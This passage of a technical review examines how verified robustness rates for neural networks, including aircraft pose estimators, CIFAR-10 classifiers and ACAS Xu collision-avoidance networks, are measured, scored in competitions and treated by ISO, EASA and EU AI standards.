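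A range this large is of little use for an acceptance decision. Wong and colleagues could have avoided it by counting the points within a tolerance, which would have taken no further verification because the exact solver had already calculated a worst case for every test point. They drew margins of allowable error on their plots of the noise-free results, and observed that most points in the upper ranges met them. Per-point results would let an assessor calculate both the mean and the proportion within tolerance. Both are useful because a few very accurate points can offset a bad one in the mean, while the proportion counts an error just over the tolerance the same as one ten times the tolerance.

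For Collins Aerospace's remaining-life networks, 45 of 62 properties were proved, or 73%. But the properties were competition problems, not a sample of the equipment's operating conditions, so the 73% can't be read as the estimator's verified rate in service.

### One aircraft network, two verification methods

The clearest verified rates for a camera-based estimator come from a network that helps locate a parked airplane. For each of 23 keypoints, which are fixed places on the airplane's surface, the network produces a heatmap whose brightest pixel marks the keypoint's most likely location. A geometric algorithm then calculates the airplane's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and works on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

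Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), a team from Carnegie Mellon and Boeing, developed the first method for this network in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*. Two members of the team, Luo and Liu (2026), presented a second method in *From Decoupled to Coupled* and ran both on the same images.

Their perturbation set is more realistic than independent noise on each pixel. They pasted people and vehicles of the kind found at airports into a recorded image X₀, producing altered versions X₁ to Xₙ. The set contains every blend of these images:

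X = w₀X₀ + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

This covers a vehicle at every degree of transparency, but only in the places where the team pasted it, so a certificate would not cover the same vehicle slightly further to the left. Luo and colleagues list moving objects as future work. Both teams also tested changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in brightness and up to 1% in contrast, which are far smaller than those a passing cloud causes.

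The full tolerance allows an error of 10° in each angle, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third. These limits scale together, so half tolerance allows 5°, 2 m and 10 m, and one-tenth tolerance allows 1°, 0.4 m and 2 m.

A verifier checks the keypoints, not the pose, so someone has to convert the pose tolerance into limits on keypoint errors. The first method gives each keypoint its own rectangle, which has to be small because the pose must stay acceptable even if all 23 keypoints reach their worst corners at once. The second method sets a joint limit on all the errors. Luo and Liu illustrate the difference with two keypoints in a 3 by 3 pixel image, where the vertical and horizontal errors of both keypoints must add up to between −1 and 1. If the first keypoint moves one pixel up and one to the right, its errors cancel out and the joint limit is met. The separate rectangles reject this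 outcome because they allow that keypoint to move only sideways.

These are the results with one object added away from the airplane:

| Tolerance | Images counted | Passed random sampling | Certified, joint limit | Certified, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 | 200 | 199 | 95 |
| Half | 198 | 198 | 196 | 0 |
| One-fifth | 190 | 190 | 136 | 0 |
| One-tenth | 97 | 86 | 10 | 0 |

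At half tolerance, the same network has a verified rate of 99% with one method and 0% with the other. The choice of method alone therefore determines whether the network would meet every plausible pass mark or none.

Most of this gap probably comes from how the pose requirement was translated into rectangles for the keypoint errors. Luo and colleagues had measured how much the rectangles leave out. They drew random pose errors within the tolerance and checked whether the matching keypoint errors fitted inside the rectangles. At half tolerance, only about 2 in a million did. The first method therefore tested a much stricter requirement than the pose requirement, so its failures are weak evidence about the network.

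The first method also has an adjustable safety factor that shrinks the rectangles further. With two added objects and the full tolerance, raising this factor from 1 to 1.5 cut the verified rate from 55.0% to 16.9%. The higher factor guards against error in the linear approximation used to translate pose to keypoints. With a factor of 1, about 0.1% of the sampled extreme keypoint errors broke the pose tolerance even though they were inside the rectangles. Raising the factor to 1.5 reduced this to about 7 in a million.

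So a certificate from the first method is proof about the keypoints but only strong evidence about the pose. The joint limits depend on the same kind of approximation, and Luo and Liu prove soundness for the keypoints. If the safety requirement concerns the airplane's position, an assessor would need separate evidence for the step from keypoints to pose.

### The undecided images

The row for one-tenth tolerance shows that a low verified rate can leave the true rate largely unknown. The verifier certified 10 of the 97 images. To get an upper limit on the true rate, Luo and Liu drew 100 random blends from each image's perturbation set and checked the keypoints. Eleven images failed, each with a genuine counterexample. The other 76 are undecided, so the true proportion of robust images could be anywhere from 10% to 89%.

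The method first calculates a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce, along with some it couldn't. An exact solver then searches this set for a heatmap whose brightest pixels break the limit. If there is none, the image is certified. If the solver finds one, that doesn't prove a failure, because the heatmap may be one that no permitted image would produce. Exact solving doesn't make up for the loose bounds on the set, and the excess in those bounds uses up a larger share of the tolerance as the tolerance shrinks.

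The same problem affects the results for objects pasted over the airplane. At full tolerance, the verified rate with the joint limit fell from 95.4% with one object to 51.6% with four. Luo and Liu conclude that the network concentrates on the airplane and is more vulnerable to objects that cover part of it. They may well be right, but these figures are weak evidence, because random sampling found no failure in any of the images at this tolerance and Luo and Liu report that covering the airplane makes the calculated sets much larger. The sampling at one-tenth tolerance is better evidence, since 76% of images passed with one object on the airplane and 89% passed with one object elsewhere.

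With two objects on the airplane, the method certified 148 images at full tolerance and 150 at half tolerance. The second count should not be higher, because any image that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. The solver may have behaved differently in the two runs, or the runs may have used different random blends. Repeating a test can also shift the rate. For two objects away from the airplane, the first method certified 55.0% of images in the original study and 52.5% when Luo and Liu ran it again. A difference of two or three points can decide whether a result close to the pass mark passes.

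Both methods are practical at this scale. The joint method took about 12 seconds per image with one object away from the airplane, and about four minutes with four objects on it. Luo and colleagues also verified a much larger network, a ResNet-18 with about 12 million parameters, against small blocks of random pixels. With a generous tolerance of 15°, 6 m and 30 m, they certified 93.5% of images with the blocks away from the airplane and 94.0% with the blocks on its keypoints. Images with blocks on the keypoints took 26 minutes each on average, so checking 200 of them one after another would take more than three and a half days.

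### Which images count

In the table of results, the number of images counted falls from 200 to 97 as the tolerance gets stricter. Luo and Liu define the verified rate as a share of the images for which the network's keypoint errors were acceptable before anyone altered the image. At one-tenth tolerance, the network was already outside the limit on 103 of the 200 images, and those images drop out of the calculation. Putting them back changes the rate:

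| Tolerance | Certified | Share of initially acceptable images | Share of all 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 199 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Half | 196 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| One-fifth | 136 | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| One-tenth | 10 | 10.3% | 5.0% |

Dividing by only the initially acceptable images is reasonable for studying how often a disturbance might spoil a good estimate, but it creates a bad incentive when used for acceptance. Suppose one network is accurate on all 200 images and a verifier certifies 180 of them, while another is accurate on only 40 and the verifier certifies 38. The first scores 90% and the second 95%. A pass mark of 92% would approve the second network and reject the first, although the second is wrong on 160 images before any disturbance.

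Multiplying the conditional rate by the initial accuracy corrects this by giving a share of all images. At one-tenth tolerance, that share is 10/97 × 97/200 = 10/200. A report that states both factors is more useful to an assessor, because the conditional rate alone hides the more serious weakness. Comparing conditional rates across tolerances is also misleading, because each row of the table describes a different group of images. Only the images on which the network was most accurate remain at the strictest tolerance.

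Even closely related studies can use the same term for different fractions. Luo and colleagues count images with an acceptable initial pose, while Luo and Liu count images with acceptable initial keypoints. In the test with four objects on the airplane, the denominator at full tolerance also fell from 196 to 126, because the researchers placed objects at random and few images had four on the airplane. Images in which the airplane fills more of the frame are probably over-represented among the 126.

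### Guarantees for a whole range of positions

All of these certificates apply around recorded images. Pointing the camera at a flat object of known shape allows a broader guarantee, because geometry determines what the image should look like from any position, so the true answer is known even where no image was recorded.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, used this to set one error limit for an entire region. They derived a model of the camera from its specifications and the object's shape, and used it to generate black-and-white images from a grid of poses. They trained a network to recover the pose from such images and measured its error at every grid point. For the poses between grid points, they used this formula:

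error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error at any grid point and η is the grid spacing. L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the camera model and the network. The last term, δ, is the greatest distance between two poses that produce identical images. For a road sign that marks slow vehicles, the team used 1.58 million grid poses, with L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.1651 and δ = 0:

50 × (0.1651 + 1) + 375.4 = 433.7 mm

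The corresponding limit for rotation is 21.8°. For a small replica of runway markings, 0.3 m by 0.1 m, the limits are 2,033 mm and 31.5°. The camera was never more than 4 m from the replica, so a guarantee that the error is at most about 2 m has little practical value. The median errors were much smaller, at 57 mm for the sign and 128 mm for the markings.

A single limit for the region also makes acceptance all or nothing. The formula certifies every pose at a tolerance of 434 mm but none at 400 mm, even though most errors are far smaller. The argument behind the formula also works for each grid point separately. If the measured error at one point is 60 mm, the error at any pose within 50 mm of it is at most about 118 mm. The share of grid points whose bound is within the tolerance would give a verified rate for the region that doesn't depend on which images someone happened to record.

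Two of the values, δ and L₁, need closer examination before an assessor relies on them. The team set δ to zero because no two grid poses produced the same image, but they acknowledge that poses a tiny distance apart must produce the same image, since an image has a limited number of pixels. The true δ is therefore above zero, although a small δ would add only slightly more than its own size to the limit. L₁ is a bigger concern. In a black-and-white image a pixel flips all at once, so an arbitrarily small movement can change the image by a whole pixel, and strictly speaking no finite constant limits the rate of change. Until someone resolves this problem, the 434 mm is best treated as a maximum measured on a dense grid plus a plausible margin.

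As with the fuel sensor, the comparison with conventional methods shows a trade-off between ordinary and worst-case error. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested five geometric algorithms on 20,000 simulated images of the sign. The best had a median position error of 3.7 mm, about a fifteenth of the network's. But one algorithm failed, and the other four produced a usable estimate for only 70 to 86% of the images. Their largest rotation errors were between 66° and 82°, because the sign looks almost the same after a turn of 120°. The network produced an estimate for every image, with a largest rotation error of 11.5°, but it had an advantage because the team had excluded the confusing orientations from the region it was trained on.

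*Perception with Guarantees* uses no trained estimator. For each image, its method returns a set of poses guaranteed to contain the true one. Beforehand, the method divides the range of possible poses into boxes and calculates which pixels the object could cover for each box. When an image arrives, it discards the boxes whose poses couldn't have produced that image. It then trims the remaining boxes based on where the object's corners could be in the image.

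The true pose was inside the set for all 100 simulated landing images and all 138 photographs of a real sign. Since the method comes with a proof, this result mainly checks its assumptions and software. The size of the sets is more informative. For a runway marking of the number 30, the average set filled 0.16% of the volume of poses considered. For the real sign, the average was 5.54% with raw images and 1.17% after some noise was removed.

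These small percentages of the volume can still mean a large uncertainty in each dimension, because a pose has six dimensions. A box with 0.16% of the volume extends over about 34% of the range in each dimension, and one with 1.17% over about 48%. The positions in the sign experiment covered 1 m in each direction, so the larger box would leave an uncertainty of almost half a metre. The actual sets have more complicated shapes, and may be narrow in some directions and long in others.

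A pass mark for this method would have to be the share of images for which the set is small enough for the task, because the proof already ensures that the set contains the true pose. Aviation similarly compares a protection level with an alert limit. The method assumes that the object is fully visible and alone in the image, that its edges never drop out, and that noise affects at most 1% of the pixels, a figure the researchers chose by examining their own recordings. These assumptions would need their own evidence. Processing each image took 2 to 3.5 seconds. An airliner on approach travels well over 100 m in that time, although the researchers expect a faster implementation to help.

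### Finding the runway first

A pose estimator is useful only if the object is in the picture, so Santa Cruz and colleagues add a detection step. The network estimates a pose, and the camera model generates images for a fine grid of poses within the guaranteed error of that estimate. The detector reports the object only if one of these images matches the real one exactly. For clean images, the researchers prove that this produces no false alarms and no misses, although the guarantee against misses depends on the same constant L₁. For noisy images, the match can only be approximate. They can still prove that there are no misses, but they can rule out false alarms only if every other object looks different enough.

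To deal with other objects in the scene, the method divides the poses into regions and, for each region, hides the pixels that the target could not cover from any pose in that region. A test with the replica runway markings and a real camera used a narrow region, with 20 cm of freedom in two directions, none in the third, and about 11° in one angle. The pose error stayed within the guaranteed limit in the twelve example frames shown.

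A real landing system has to cover far more than these guarantees do. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) defines an operating domain for runway detectors that extends from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, with up to 30° of roll on the most distant segment. Its dataset has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports, all in good weather. At 6,000 m, a runway 45 m wide is more than 130 times its own width away. The camera was never farther from the replica markings than about 13 times their longer side, so the guarantees for them correspond at best to the last part of an approach.

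Learned object detectors can handle that range of conditions, but *Perception with Guarantees* notes that for them, too, only local robustness can be verified. A verified rate for a runway detector would thus be the share of individual images for which the box around the runway is verified to stay within a position tolerance. The denominator also needs care, because most of the airports have several runways, and a single image can show one inside the operating domain and another just outside it. Bougacha and colleagues label the two cases separately, so an assessor could state in advance whether a failure on the runway outside the domain counts.

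The detector is also only the first of three stages in the system they describe. The system crops the image around the box, a second network finds the runway corners in the crop, and a geometric calculation gives the pose. This is nearly the same arrangement as in the airplane studies, and Luo and colleagues name automatic landing as a possible use of their method. The rates for the separate stages don't carry over directly to the whole system. If a verifier certifies each network on 95% of images, the failures may fall on different images, so only 90% of images are guaranteed to be certified for both. Even that holds only if the perturbation set for the corner network includes every crop that the detector's tolerance permits.

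## How has verified accuracy been used to judge classifiers and collision-avoidance networks?

Researchers were scoring image classifiers by the share of inputs a verifier can certify long before they scored estimators that way. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe verified accuracy as the primary metric in research on training provably robust networks. This metric divides by all the test images, so its denominator doesn't shrink as it does in the airplane studies.

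### CIFAR-10 and its two noise levels

The usual test set is CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. At a noise level of 2/255, each of the 3,072 values may rise or fall by up to 2, and at 8/255 by up to 8. Melis and colleagues chose these levels by convention, to match earlier papers, rather than from a camera's specification.

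The table gives clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly, followed by verified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) collects the results from 2020 to 2024. CC-Dist comes from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), and AD-CERT comes from Melis and colleagues, who also list SortNet.

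| Training method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 71.52% / 53.97% | 46.29% / 33.38% |
| Improved IBP (2021) | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
| SortNet (2022) | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| SABR (2023) | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| MTL-IBP (2024) | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |

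Verified accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points in six years at 2/255, but ordinary ReLU networks gained only about 2.5 points at 8/255. SortNet does better at 8/255 because its architecture keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised SortNet's verified accuracy there to 41.78% by adding generated images to the training data.

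Some of the progress came from better tuning. Kaulen and colleagues searched systematically for good training settings and got CROWN-IBP, the oldest method in the table, to 76.78% clean and 59.86% verified accuracy at 2/255, a gain of over five points on each measure. At 8/255, plain interval bound propagation (IBP), a training method from 2019, reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% verified accuracy, the latter only half a point below AD-CERT's.

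Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images used for the published score. When the team tuned on separate images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. An acceptance test would have the same weakness if developers could tune against its inputs. Results also varied between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist at 2/255 is barely larger, at 0.65 points.

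Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image makes the score more practical. It left the comparison between methods on CIFAR-10 unchanged and, for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Training for the score

Once verified accuracy became the target, researchers began to train networks that were easier to verify. The older approach, adversarial training, searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and teaches the network to label the altered image correctly. The result usually withstands attacks well, but a verifier can prove very little about it. Certified training adds a penalty based on the verifier's own bounds. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises:

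(1 − α) × (loss on the worst perturbation found) + α × (loss on the interval bounds)

The first term is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and the second is an upper bound, so α sets a compromise between them. Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet they work best for training. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the penalty change more abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise.

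De Palma's comparison shows how much the choice of training matters. The "teacher" and "student" below have the same architecture, but the teacher had adversarial training, while the student had certified training guided by the teacher. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard collection of adversarial searches, and the verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

| | Teacher, 2/255 | Student, 2/255 | Teacher, 8/255 | Student, 8/255 |
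|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.23% | 81.55% | 78.16% | 55.13% |
| Correct under attack | 73.26% | 70.71% | 41.62% | 36.80% |
| Verified (first 500 images) | 1.2% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, the student's verified accuracy is more than 50 times the teacher's, although the attack succeeded slightly more often against the student. The teacher's true robustness could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%, so the teacher may well be the more robust of the two. As with the Airbus networks, the score therefore depends partly on how easy each network is to analyze.

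The student's 64.4% is a real guarantee that the teacher lacks, because a sound verifier never certifies an image that can fail, however the network was trained. As with the fuel sensor, though, clean accuracy is lower. At 8/255 the student mislabels 45% of unaltered images, about twice as many as the teacher. The student would meet a pass mark of 30% for verified accuracy and the teacher would not, so any such criterion also needs a minimum clean accuracy.

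The compromise between clean and verified accuracy can be adjusted. Melis and colleagues gradually lowered α on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy kept rising, while verified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply once the penalty on the bounds became too weak. A single pair of scores shows only one point on this curve, so Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to report the whole range of achievable pairs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR can reach 81.96% clean and 64.11% verified accuracy, and MTL-IBP 79.87% and 64.54%. Neither is better on both measures, so a buyer would have to decide whether about two points of clean accuracy matter more than about half a point of verified accuracy.

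### Do overlapping classes limit the score?

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) reports that the best verified accuracy at 2/255 had risen only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% by 2023. Zhang and Sun argue that this is partly because some images are ambiguous. A photograph of a dog from behind, for example, can look just like a cat. If identical images can belong to two classes, every classifier must be wrong some of the time. The lowest error rate any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error.

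Robustness makes the problem worse, because the label must stay the same throughout the perturbation set. For example, suppose a single reading determines the class. Readings from 0 to 10 always belong to the first class and readings from 10 to 20 to the second, all are equally common, and noise may shift a reading by up to 1. A classifier that switches at 10 makes no errors on clean readings, but noise can push any reading between 9 and 11 across the boundary, so at most 90% of readings are robust. Moving the boundary doesn't help, because one class loses at least as many robust readings as the other gains.

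Zhang and Sun generalise this by blurring each class's probability distribution over the perturbation set, which is a convolution. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. From the blurred distribution they calculate an upper limit on the verified accuracy of any classifier. For a synthetic data set with two crescent-shaped classes, the limit is 85.72%, and a network with certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the limit is 67.49%, and AD-CERT is within 2.5 points of it at 65.08%.

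If the figure is right, a pass mark of 70% on this benchmark would be impossible to meet. However, calculating the figure requires knowing how probable every possible image is in each class. A formula gives these probabilities for the crescents, but Zhang and Sun had to estimate them for CIFAR-10 using kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability at each known image and adds up the bumps. Because each image has 3,072 values, the known images are far apart, and the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

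The other assumption is that the classes overlap, but some researchers think that real data sets are well separated. In the one-reading example, removing all readings between 9 and 11 would raise the limit from 90% to 100%. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression destroy information, and that human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they were shown. This is good evidence that some images are ambiguous, but it does not establish how many lie within 2/255 of an image from another class.

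De Palma's attack results give a further reason to doubt the supposed limit of 67.49%. The teacher labelled 73.26% of test images correctly under attack, almost six points above that limit. This doesn't disprove the limit, because an attack can miss failures. But if the limit holds, AutoAttack must have missed a harmful perturbation on nearly 6 of every 100 test images. The argument for a limit is sound, and a limit below 100% is plausible for ambiguous images, but 67.49% is too uncertain to use in setting a pass mark.

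A similar limit applies to estimators. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 m and two recordings with true distances of 20.0 m and 21.2 m have overlapping perturbation sets. No estimate for a reading in the overlap can be within 0.5 m of both distances, so at most one of the two inputs can be certified. The same limit applies whenever the sets overlap and the true values differ by more than twice the tolerance. An engineer can check the recorded data for such pairs before training, without a density estimate.

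### Why one noise level can mislead

A certificate at noise level 8/255 also holds at 2/255, so a network's verified accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high as at 8/255. The result at 8/255 does not show how much higher it is, and two networks can rank in the opposite order at the two levels. The following table uses invented figures for two classifiers and ten images. For each image, it lists the largest noise level, in steps of 1/255, at which the label provably stays correct.

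| Network | Noise withstood by each image | Verified at 2/255 | Verified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 9, 10 | 90% | 20% |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 | 70% | 50% |

A is better at 2/255 and B is better at 8/255. Published results contain similar reversals, such as the CIFAR-10 scores that *LipNeXt* (2026) lists for two earlier networks, AOL and SLL. SLL leads by 64.8% to 64.0% at 36/255, but AOL leads by 49.0% to 47.1% at 108/255. These scores aren't comparable with those at 2/255 and 8/255, because levels such as 36/255 usually limit the total length of the perturbation, not the change in each value.

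In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues object that verified accuracy depends heavily on the chosen noise level and doesn't show how robust the network is on each image. They build on earlier work by Bosman and others that records each image's critical noise level, the largest level the network withstands on that image. The spread of these values over many images is the network's robustness distribution. It gives the verified accuracy at every noise level, as the rows of the table do for A and B.

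Kielhöfer and colleagues propose summarizing this distribution with one number, the robustness margin. The user chooses an acceptable share of failures, σ, and the margin is the highest noise level at which no more than that share of inputs fail. If σ is 20%, at least eight of the ten images must withstand the noise, so A's margin is 4/255 and B's is 1/255.

The choice of σ can reverse the ranking too. If half the images may fail, A's margin is 6/255 and B's is 9/255. Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that the order may change with σ, but they consider σ easier to choose because engineers already work with acceptable failure rates. Their argument is reasonable for a benchmark with no natural noise level, but weaker for a sensor whose specification states its maximum error. For such a sensor, the two measures lead to the same decision, because at least 95% of inputs withstand the specified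 noise exactly when the 5% margin is at least as large as that noise. The margin also shows how much noise the network could tolerate beyond the specification.

The team tested the idea on three networks that classify handwritten digits. One had the largest average critical noise level of the networks in an earlier study, and another had the largest minimum. With σ at 5%, their margins were equal. An average can be high because a few images withstand a lot of noise, so a high average doesn't show that a network meets a requirement for the weakest 5%.

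Finding a critical noise level takes more work than a single check. The researchers searched from 0.001 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002, about 200 levels. Halving the range each time would take around eight verifier runs per image. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant L avoid most of this cost. For noise that limits each pixel value separately, Brau and colleagues give a formula that simplifies to:

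certified noise level = (highest class score − second-highest score) / 2L

If the scores are 3.0 and 1.0 and L = 1, noise up to 1.0 cannot change the label. The calculation needs only the network's ordinary output, but the result may be well below the image's true critical level.

A network that is often wrong can still have a large margin, because Kielhöfer and colleagues include only images that the network labels correctly without noise. Counting the misclassified images as withstanding no noise would fix this, but every network with a clean accuracy below 95%, including all the CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier tables, would then have a 5% margin of zero.

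### Collision avoidance and whole input regions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural-network version uses 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, to replace a very large table of advisories. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Verification of these networks is not measured as a percentage of recorded inputs.

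Katz, Barrett and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4° of straight ahead, and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. A proof covers every combination of the five inputs within the stated ranges, including those between recorded cases. A single counterexample means that the network fails the property, even if it gives an acceptable advisory everywhere else in the region.

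Such proofs are possible partly because each network has only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the region into smaller boxes and bound the output over each one. Engineers also know what the output should be throughout the region without labeling each point. A camera image has far more inputs, and nobody can describe all the images that contain a frog by giving a range for each pixel.

The distance estimator with eight ranging sensors is more like ACAS Xu than CIFAR-10. An engineer could require that whenever all eight sensors read between 4 and 6 m, the estimate is below 7 m. The engineer could use a few such requirements, each of which must hold without exception, alongside a verified rate for recorded inputs. These requirements would be coarser than the 0.5 m tolerance, but they would also cover unrecorded readings.

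Proving all ten ACAS Xu properties would not show that the networks are safe in all situations. The properties cover selected parts of the input space, and some apply only to particular networks. Each property also concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds. The percentage of properties proved does not measure the share of encounters in which the system works.

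### How the verification competition keeps score

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes the ACAS Xu properties among its problems. Its results rate the verifiers rather than the networks, although they also look like marks out of 100. A proof and a counterexample both earn 10 points, so a tool that proves 40 of 100 problems and refutes the other 60 earns the maximum of 1,000, even though the networks fail most of their requirements. If the tool proves 90 of another 100 problems and leaves 10 undecided, it earns only 900, although those networks are probably much better.

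Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain how these points become a ranking. For each set of problems, the organisers divide each tool's points by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. They then add up each tool's scores across the sets, so a set of ten problems counts as much as a set of 200. A score of 100 means only that no other tool did better on that set, and all the tools might have left most of it undecided.

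The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer discourages guessing. Guessing "proved" on problems a tool can't decide raises its score on average only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. But most problems have no answer key, so a false proof on them is penalized only if another tool reports a violation and produces a working counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof scores 10 points.

The choice of problems also affects the ranking. In 2025, a problem set entered the regular track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it, and an extended track if it received fewer votes but at least one. Voting is a reasonable way to choose problems for a contest among tools, but the chosen problems are not a representative sample of the conditions in which any of the networks would operate.

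## What do AI and safety standards now require?

Benchmark scores have no legal effect, but a standard or a law can decide whether a product reaches the market. None of the main AI standards and laws sets a minimum verified rate or any other pass mark for robustness tests. Most let the developer choose the figure, and some require the developer to set it before the assessment. Levy and Perl (2026) found the same gap in AI law generally in *Bounding the Black Box*. The EU AI Act, the risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call on developers to keep risk acceptable, but none defines acceptable risk numerically.

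The documents differ in subject and legal force. The 24029 series, from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes guidance and rules for aviation. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions of all kinds. Companies follow ISO and IEC documents voluntarily unless a contract, a regulator or a law requires them to.

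| Document | Status | Who chooses the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods | Standard, August 2023 | Developer, but the property must hold throughout a domain |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, statistical methods | Draft, voting closed April 2026 | Developer, before the assessment |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, Issue 02 March 2024, Issue 03 proposed June 2026 | Applicant, if the agency accepts it |
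| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | Organisation defines its own indicators |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, June 2022 | Developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, December 2024 | Developer |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, January 2024 | Nobody, since it contains no requirements |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law in force, main duties postponed | Provider |

### A property that must hold throughout a domain

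ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which include verifiers. An engineer can express a stability property as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the variation stays below a threshold. This threshold corresponds to the limit δ in a stability proof. The engineer can also look for the largest domain on which the network is stable, which is similar to finding the critical noise level of an image.

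A stability criterion is used to decide whether such a property holds. ISO/IEC requires the property to hold throughout a stated domain, "not just for a specific set of examples", so success on the validation data alone is not enough. The developer must state the domain, the range of outputs and the expected property. A classifier's decision must hold for every input in the domain, and an estimator's output must remain stable across it. The wording does not provide for a percentage, so whether a verified rate can satisfy the criterion depends on what counts as the domain.

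Suppose a verifier certifies 960 of 1,000 recorded inputs to the distance estimator. If the domain of each criterion is the set of perturbations around one input, each certificate satisfies a separate criterion. The standard accepts such local properties, for example that an image of a car must keep its label under every rotation of up to 5°. The developer has then met 960 criteria and has not shown that it meets the other 40, so the 96% is the share of criteria shown to be met and is not itself a criterion.

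If the domain is all 1,000 perturbation sets, the verified rate must be 100%. This choice of domain is doubtful, because the standard requires clearly defined attributes to determine the domain, and here a list of recordings does. If the domain is everything the car may encounter, even 100% is not enough, because the readings between the recorded ones remain unproved.

A verified rate below 100% therefore fails the criterion, and a rate of 100% meets it only for the neighbourhoods of the recorded inputs. ISO/IEC considers the criterion suitable where the expected answers are known to be similar. An engineer cannot simply apply it to the whole operating domain of an estimator, because the output should change as the vehicle ahead gets closer. The engineer would have to divide the domain into small boxes and prove for each one that the estimate stays close to the readings.

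If eight sensors each measure up to 100 m, dividing their readings into boxes 1 m wide gives 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, boxes. Checking them all at a thousandth of a second each would take more than 300,000 years. But all eight sensors observe the same vehicle, so most combinations of readings never occur in normal operation. If each of the other seven readings is always in one of five boxes around the first sensor's reading, only 100 × 5⁷, or about 7.8 million, boxes remain, and checking them would take just over two hours. The proof would then cover the whole domain when the sensors agree, but not when a faulty sensor disagrees with the rest.

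The standard also allows comparisons between networks only if they perform the same task and the developer uses the criterion on the same domain and to prove the same objective. Two suppliers' verified rates of 95% therefore can't be compared under the standard if each supplier used its own recordings and noise limits.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A percentage fits better in the third part of the series, which covers statistical methods. The text of that part dates from 8 December 2025, and ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026. ISO/IEC still lists it as under development, so its rules may change.

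Under the ISO/IEC draft, a developer must specify the robustness objectives and metrics at the start of a project, define thresholds and justify them in writing. A developer who sets no threshold at the start must instead define one during design and development, after evaluating the network's baseline performance. A developer could therefore measure a pass rate of 83% and then choose a threshold of 80%. This would still satisfy the draft's requirement to set the threshold before the formal assessment. The written justification would be the only safeguard against a lenient choice.

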